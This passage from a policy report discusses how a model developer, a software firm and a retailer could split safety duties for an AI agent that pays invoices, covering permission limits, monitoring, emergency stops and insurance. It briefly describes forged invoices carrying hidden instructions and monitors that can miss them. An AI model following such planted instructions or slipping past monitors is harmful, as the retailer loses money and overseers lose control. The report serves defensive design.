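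## How could the measures be divided along the chain?

For most business agents, the law leaves the model developer, the software company and the retailer to divide the safety work among themselves. If they divide it badly, two of them may pay for much the same test while nobody checks whether a supplier really changed banks.

### Rules for dividing the work

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that each party secure the layers of an agent that it controls, which include the model, the safeguards around it, the harness and the tools. Developers train the model to resist prompt injection and consider how customers are likely to use it. Deployers isolate the agent, restrict its access, watch for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs. Users decide how much to entrust to it. The Forum also sees a role for outsiders that the agent deals with, such as merchants, which may be able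 to detect what the agent is authorised to do. The retailer's bank could similarly refuse any payment from the agent's login above a fixed sum, whatever the model and the harness do.

Who controls each layer matters because the layers fail in different ways. A model may follow a hidden instruction on one run and ignore it on the next, whereas a payment limit in ordinary software works the same way every time. The Forum therefore advises setting firm limits outside the agent's reasoning, which is a job for whoever controls the tools and permissions.

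It is not always clear who is the developer and who is the deployer. The Forum describes developers in one place as those who build "the agent or its underlying system" and in another as those responsible for the models. A software company that builds on someone else's model could count as a developer under the first description and a deployer under the second. A party can also control a setting without understanding its risks. The retailer may decide whether the agent can open web links without knowing that opening a link can leak data.

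Another rule assigns tasks by knowledge and ability. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises an organisation to take on a task if it has the information and capability to do something useful, could develop that capability, or has substantially more to work with than others in the chain. The guide is mainly for model developers, but the rule also suits the invoice example. The software company would run the forged-invoice test even if it employed nobody who knows about invoices, because it could hire someone. However, several parties may qualify for the same task. Both the developer and the software company can test for hidden instructions, so each might wait for the other.

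One way to break such ties, taken from the economics of accident law, is to give the task to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose the software company has 200 retailers as customers. If each retailer paid a programmer £2,000 to make the agent hold payments after a change of bank details, the total would be £400,000. The software company could add the same safeguard once for perhaps £5,000. Phoning the supplier is cheaper for the retailer, whose clerks already have the number. But the parties may not know these costs in advance, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own. The principle also works best when one precaution is enough, whereas protection against hidden instructions needs both a more resistant model and narrower permissions.

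### Writing the duties down

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want each party to give the companies further down the chain a "responsibility envelope" before launch. This document sets out the party's duties and where its power to intervene ends. If something goes wrong, detailed records of the run would help determine each party's share of the responsibility.

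A party's share depends on whether it could reasonably have foreseen the harm and on how much it contributed. Its contribution is the probability of the harm as things were, minus the probability if its relevant decisions had been neutralised. Suppose a particular forged invoice had a 60% chance of getting paid:

| Party | Chance of payment without this party's mistake | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
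| Model developer | 50% | 10 points |
| Software company | 10% | 50 points |
| Retailer | 20% | 40 points |

The contributions add up to more than 60 points because either the software company or the retailer could have prevented most of the risk alone. If all three parties could have foreseen the forgery and together bear all the responsibility, their shares are 10%, 50% and 40%. If the developer could not have foreseen it, its share falls to zero. The definitions don't specify whether its 10% would then pass to the other two or to regulators, certifiers and other institutions, which Hu and colleagues hold responsible for gaps they could have closed.

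In practice, nobody knows these probabilities. Hu and colleagues trained monitors to predict partway through a run whether an agent would fail, and on four benchmarks the monitors did much better than chance. In one set of web-browsing tasks, for example, a badly aimed search about a quarter of the way through carried a 51% risk of failure. Such a warning could help someone stop a run early, but it doesn't identify who was at fault. Hu and colleagues blame the maker of the search tool for not specifying what it should retrieve, but the model might have chosen the wrong search terms.

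Hu and colleagues also set very demanding conditions for launch. The parties would have to test every combination of components that could operate together. An agent with ten tools, any of which could work with any others, has about 1,000 combinations, and one with 20 tools has over a million. Hu and colleagues respond to complaints about cost by arguing that the real obstacle for agents is a lack of trust. That may be true of the market as a whole, but a ten-person company would still have to pay for the tests. The proposal's written list of duties is more practical and costs little.

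For the invoice agent, the rules mostly lead to the same division of measures. It makes sense for whoever controls a permission to limit it, and for whoever knows the most about a failure to test for it. When two parties could do the same job, they can decide based on cost and record the result in the contract.

### What 272 experts thought

Experts on AI risk tend to place the most responsibility at the top of the chain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantive contributions to research or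 policy.

The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one. For each risk, they rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing it, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of experts chose the median and at least 90% were within one point of it.

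Experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues describe deployers' responsibility as moderate to high for many risks.

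These ratings are good evidence that few experts would let model developers hand their duties to customers, but much weaker evidence about how to divide the work on an invoice agent. The experts were not dividing a fixed total, so a 5 for the developer does not rule out a 5 for the software company. They also agreed least in the middle of the scale, where much of the uncertainty about deployers lies. The paper's own summary is inconsistent in this range, describing users' responsibility as at most moderate in one place and as moderate to high in another.

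The survey also used "responsibility" to cover three things: who should lead, who has the skills and resources, and who contributes to the harm, so a high rating could reflect any of them. The experts did not rate how well the safety measures work. Saeri and colleagues argue that action by deployers would come too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. This is plausible for a biological weapon, but a forged invoice does no damage until someone pays it, so the retailer's phone call comes in time.

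The panel may not represent the field, since some experts nominated themselves and 79% came from Europe or North America. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. A bank that buys AI would benefit if developers took on more responsibility, but the researchers report that Commonwealth Bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

### How car parts makers handle missing context

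Car manufacturers have a method for dividing safety work when the supplier doesn't know how the customer will use its product. A chip maker may design a part before anyone has designed the vehicle, so it cannot show that the part will be safe there. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". ISO (2012) devoted a clause to the method in Part 10 of the standard. It works roughly as follows:

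1. The supplier makes justified assumptions about whatever it doesn't know, as Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains. These include "assumptions of use", which are the conditions that the final system must provide.
2. The supplier derives safety requirements from the assumptions, then designs and tests the part against them.
3. It provides a safety manual that lists the assumptions and any extra requirements, according to XefraCert's *SEooC*.
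4. The integrator, the company that puts the part into a larger system, checks that the assumptions hold. A chip maker's glossary, Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling all of them.

Suppose a brake chip supplier assumes that a separate circuit will restart the chip within 10 milliseconds if it freezes, but the car manufacturer finds that its circuit takes 50 milliseconds. The supplier's safety analysis then doesn't cover this car, so one of the two companies has to change its design or show that the longer delay is safe.

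The industry needed time to get used to this. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) analyses the difficulties of applying the method across car manufacturers, their suppliers and chip makers. Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* reports that many parts makers were highly critical at first, but most now seem to have adapted, despite a lot of paperwork. Integrators can still struggle to work out which of one part's assumptions another part already meets. A talk description in IQPC's conference programme, *Conference Day 1*, adds that suppliers sometimes keep a part's scope vague to stay flexible. These sources show that a large industry can work this way, but not how many accidents the method has prevented.

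### What a model developer would have to hand over

A model is also a component whose maker doesn't know the final product. Under the same method, its developer would publish the conditions in which its safety results hold, and the software company would check that its agent meets them. The assumptions might look like this:

| Developer's assumption | How the software company checks it | What it does if the assumption fails |
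| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt always includes instructions on when to ask the user | Inspects the prompts from long runs as well as short ones | Restores the instructions or tests the agent without them |
| A run has at most 200 tool calls | Counts the calls in its records | Splits the task or asks for results from longer runs |
| The harness labels text from outsiders as untrusted | Sends test emails and looks at what reaches the model | Repairs the inbox tool |
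| Ordinary software enforces payment limits | Makes the harness receive a request above the limit | Keeps the agent on drafts until the harness refuses |

Some of the evidence for such a document already exists. The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports fewer unauthorised transactions with the confirmation policy than without it. If the document listed the policy as an assumption of use, the software company would have to either follow it or run its own tests instead.

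The developer would also list known failures, including minor ones that matter to a particular trade. If another customer had reported that the model pays duplicate invoices in different currencies, the software company could add that case to its tests before its own customers lost money. The developer would have to update the list after release, so it would need to tell customers about serious incidents without revealing which customers had reported them.

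Notice of changes matters just as much, because an assumption can stop holding when the model changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recommends that developers signal material changes such as fine-tuning and capability upgrades. The notice should also cover the services around the model, because a software company whose monitor reads reasoning summaries needs to know before the summaries stop.

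If the developer hosts a monitor, the software company needs to know what the monitor checks for, how quickly it acts and what happens to a run it stops. The developer should also list what the monitor does not check. A monitor for cyberattacks might well miss a polite email containing a fraudster's account number. Without that list, the software company might build no monitor of its own.

The comparison with car parts has limits. An engineer can measure whether a circuit restarts a chip in 10 milliseconds, but nobody can verify an assumption such as "incoming emails contain no hidden instructions". A model may also behave unexpectedly even when every stated condition holds. The software company would therefore still have to test the whole agent.

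A developer could also misuse the method by stating an assumption that a person will review every action, knowing that few customers will comply, and then blaming the customer when something goes wrong. To meet this assumption, the retailer would have to employ the 21 or so clerks that the agent was supposed to replace. A large car manufacturer can reject a chip that comes with unreasonable conditions, but a ten-person software company has little bargaining power with a model developer. The method would work better if an auditor or a group of large customers could challenge assumptions that no ordinary business can meet.

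### The invoice agent, measure by measure

The report for which Casper and Mindermann were lead writers has a companion report on agents. The companion sets out ten principles, such as least privilege and human oversight, and suggests who should do what under each. The company that builds the agent usually creates a control, and the organisation that uses the agent adjusts that control to its own work. The table applies this approach to the invoice agent and adds what each party would have to pass on.

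| Measure | Who performs it | What they hand over | Evidence the next party needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Model developer | Results and prohibited uses | An outside evaluator's report |
| Hidden-instruction tests | Developer tests the model, software company tests the agent | Failure rates and test conditions | Results for the model version and harness on sale |
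| Forged-invoice test | Software company, with the retailer's old invoices | Forgeries missed and genuine invoices held | The number of runs and a sample that the retailer can repeat |
| Permission limits | Software company builds them, retailer sets them | A list of what each tool can read and change | A demonstration that the harness refuses a forbidden payment |
| Separate login for the agent | Retailer | Credentials that expire and cover only this work | Records that distinguish the agent's actions from the clerks' |
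| Staged release | Retailer, with the software company | Errors from the trial | Written conditions for raising the payment limit |
| Monitoring | Developer across customers, software company within runs, retailer for alerts | Alerts and the records behind them | Which forgeries set off an alert, and how quickly |
| Emergency stop | Software company builds it, retailer uses it | Instructions and a contact who answers at night | A timed drill with payments in the queue |
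| Incident response | Whoever finds the fault starts it, whoever controls the faulty part fixes it | The email, the state of the ledger and the software versions | A replay that shows that the fix works |
| Change of model | Developer gives notice, software company repeats its tests | Dates and known changes in behaviour | New results before the switch |

The model developer has fewer tasks here than the Delphi ratings might suggest. The companion report likewise gives model developers a task of their own under only two of its ten principles. Those tasks are to describe the model and signal changes to it, and to test it against attacks before release. This is consistent with the Delphi ratings because the developer's largest duties concern risks that an agent inherits from its model, such as help with weapons, and the companion report mostly leaves those risks out.

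The separate login is easy to overlook. If the agent uses a clerk's account, the bank's records will show that the clerk paid the fraudster. Casper and Mindermann report a growing consensus that an agent should act on a person's behalf under its own identity, with proof of who authorised it and for what. A separate login also lets the retailer cancel the agent's access without locking out the clerk.

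The division is most likely to fail at monitoring, because three parties are watching and each may assume that another will act. Suppose the developer's monitor stops a run at 2 a.m., halfway through a batch of payments. The software company receives an error message, and the retailer's staff are asleep. Before the agent starts again, someone has to find out which payments went through. Casper and Mindermann assign the job of undoing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in, which "may be the deployer, the platform provider, or both". Sharing the job could delay a response, so the contract should name one company and set a deadline. The retailer could also hold large payments for an hour, since a bank may be unable to recover them later.

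The parties should be careful about leaving the remaining risk to human approval. Casper and Mindermann note that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both warn of "approval fatigue", in which people grow used to approval prompts and stop reading them. Anthropic's own measurements are somewhat more encouraging. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted their agents more often, so they still seem to supervise, though in a different way. The retailer should measure whether its clerks catch forged invoices, not how many approvals they give.

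### Weaker and more powerful agents

Many of these measures would be excessive for an agent that only looks up invoices for the retailer's clerks. It cannot make payments, write to suppliers or open web links. The software company would mainly need to check that the agent shows each clerk only the records that clerk may see, and that its answers are usually right. The retailer would keep a log and give clerks a way to report mistakes. The retailer would have no payments to trial, and if the agent were stopped, clerks would only have to search the ledger themselves.

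At the other extreme, an agent might open and close circuits on an electricity network. A mistake could cut off a hospital, and no payment cap would limit the damage. The network operator would want months of tests in simulation, then a period in which the agent only gives advice. An outside evaluator should repeat the most important tests, and the model developer should give that evaluator more access than ordinary customers get. Stopping the agent also needs care, because a shutdown halfway through a switching sequence could leave the network in a dangerous state. The operator needs ordinary controls that can take over, and staff who still know how to use them.

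| Party | Read-only invoice assistant | Invoice agent that can pay | Electricity-network agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Publishes conditions of use and known failures | Also gives notice of changes and relevant incidents | Also gives outside evaluators access and helps during incidents |
| Application builder | Tests access and accuracy | Also tests forgeries and builds a monitor and a stop | Also tests in simulation and gets an outside evaluation |
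| Deploying organisation | Keeps logs and collects reports | Also runs a staged trial and acts on alerts | Also requires a second approval and keeps staff who can take over |

Casper and Mindermann recommend matching tests and release conditions to an agent's autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its work. An organisation should then relax its controls only as the agent proves reliable. A company could apply this by estimating how much harm an agent could do before someone stopped it. If the invoice agent can pay out £20,000 an hour and nobody reads alerts for 12 hours overnight, it could lose £240,000. If someone always responds within an hour, the most it could lose is £20,000. The company could then qualify for lighter duties by lowering the hourly payment limit or responding to alerts faster, and either change would make the product safer.

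The estimate works for financial losses but not for every kind of harm. The agent that ranks job applicants only reads and writes text, so a scale based only on permissions would put it near the bottom, even though it could unfairly deny thousands of people an interview. A sensible scale therefore has to account for both what the agent can do and how people use its output.

### Enforcing the division without a statute

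Large customers could enforce much of this through their contracts. The Observer commentary proposes that the biggest buyers agree on minimum terms, as far as competition law allows. Sellers would have to provide independent test results relevant to the intended use, give access to evidence after an incident and fix controls that fail. The buyer could suspend the agent until the controls were fixed. Smaller customers might benefit too, since a software company is unlikely to build a less safe version just for them.

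Some buyers have begun to organise. PACT AI, a group launched in the summer of 2026, promotes independent verification of AI systems. Its members include the National Retail Federation, a US trade body, and two health systems, Mount Sinai and Denver Health. According to the commentary, the group's value will depend on whether members adopt common requirements and keep to them. For now, the best evidence that purchasing terms can change what sellers do is indirect, because it comes from the data security audits that business customers already demand. Those audits reveal little about whether an agent is safe.

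Audited standards would save each buyer from writing its own tests. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, developed with input from companies including JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, and independent auditors check whether companies meet it. The commentary offers no evidence that certified agents cause less harm than others. Testing this would require comparing incidents at certified and uncertified companies that do similar work, and few companies publish their incidents. Until someone makes that comparison, a retailer should ask which model version the auditor examined, with which permissions, and whether the tests included forged invoices. Permissions matter because a certificate for an agent that drafts payments is little evidence that the same agent is safe when allowed to send them.

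Insurers could give companies a financial reason to meet a standard, and some are already writing cover based on AIUC-1. The commentary cites cyber insurance as a precedent. Insurers made multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, a condition of cover, and companies that wanted to stay insured adopted it. This is reasonable evidence that insurers can get companies to adopt a precaution. But multi-factor authentication is well understood, and an insurer can check fairly easily whether a company has it. It is much harder to check whether an agent's monitor would catch a new kind of forgery. Casper and Mindermann describe methods for pricing agents' failures and attributing responsibility for them as "still nascent".

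The party that pays for a precaution also may not be the one that saves on insurance. Suppose one retailer in 100 loses £100,000 to a forged invoice each year, an expected loss of £1,000 per retailer. If better tests halve the risk, a fair insurer could charge each retailer £500 less. The software company's 200 customers would together save £100,000 a year, which could easily pay for the tests. But the savings go to the retailers, so the software company gains only if the lower premium leads them to choose its product or pay more for it.

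Insurers also have to worry about many customers claiming at once. In an ordinary year, those 200 retailers would claim for about two frauds, or £200,000. If a fraudster found one forgery that fooled the agent at every retailer, the claims could reach £20 million in a week. An insurer might demand lower payment caps, which would reduce the losses, or exclude AI agents from its policies.

Contracts and insurance work best when the buyer suffers the loss. The retailer loses money if its agent accepts a forged invoice, so it has a strong reason to demand a good test with forged invoices. It has less reason to pay for tests of whether its screening agent treats older applicants fairly, unless those applicants can discover the problem and sue.
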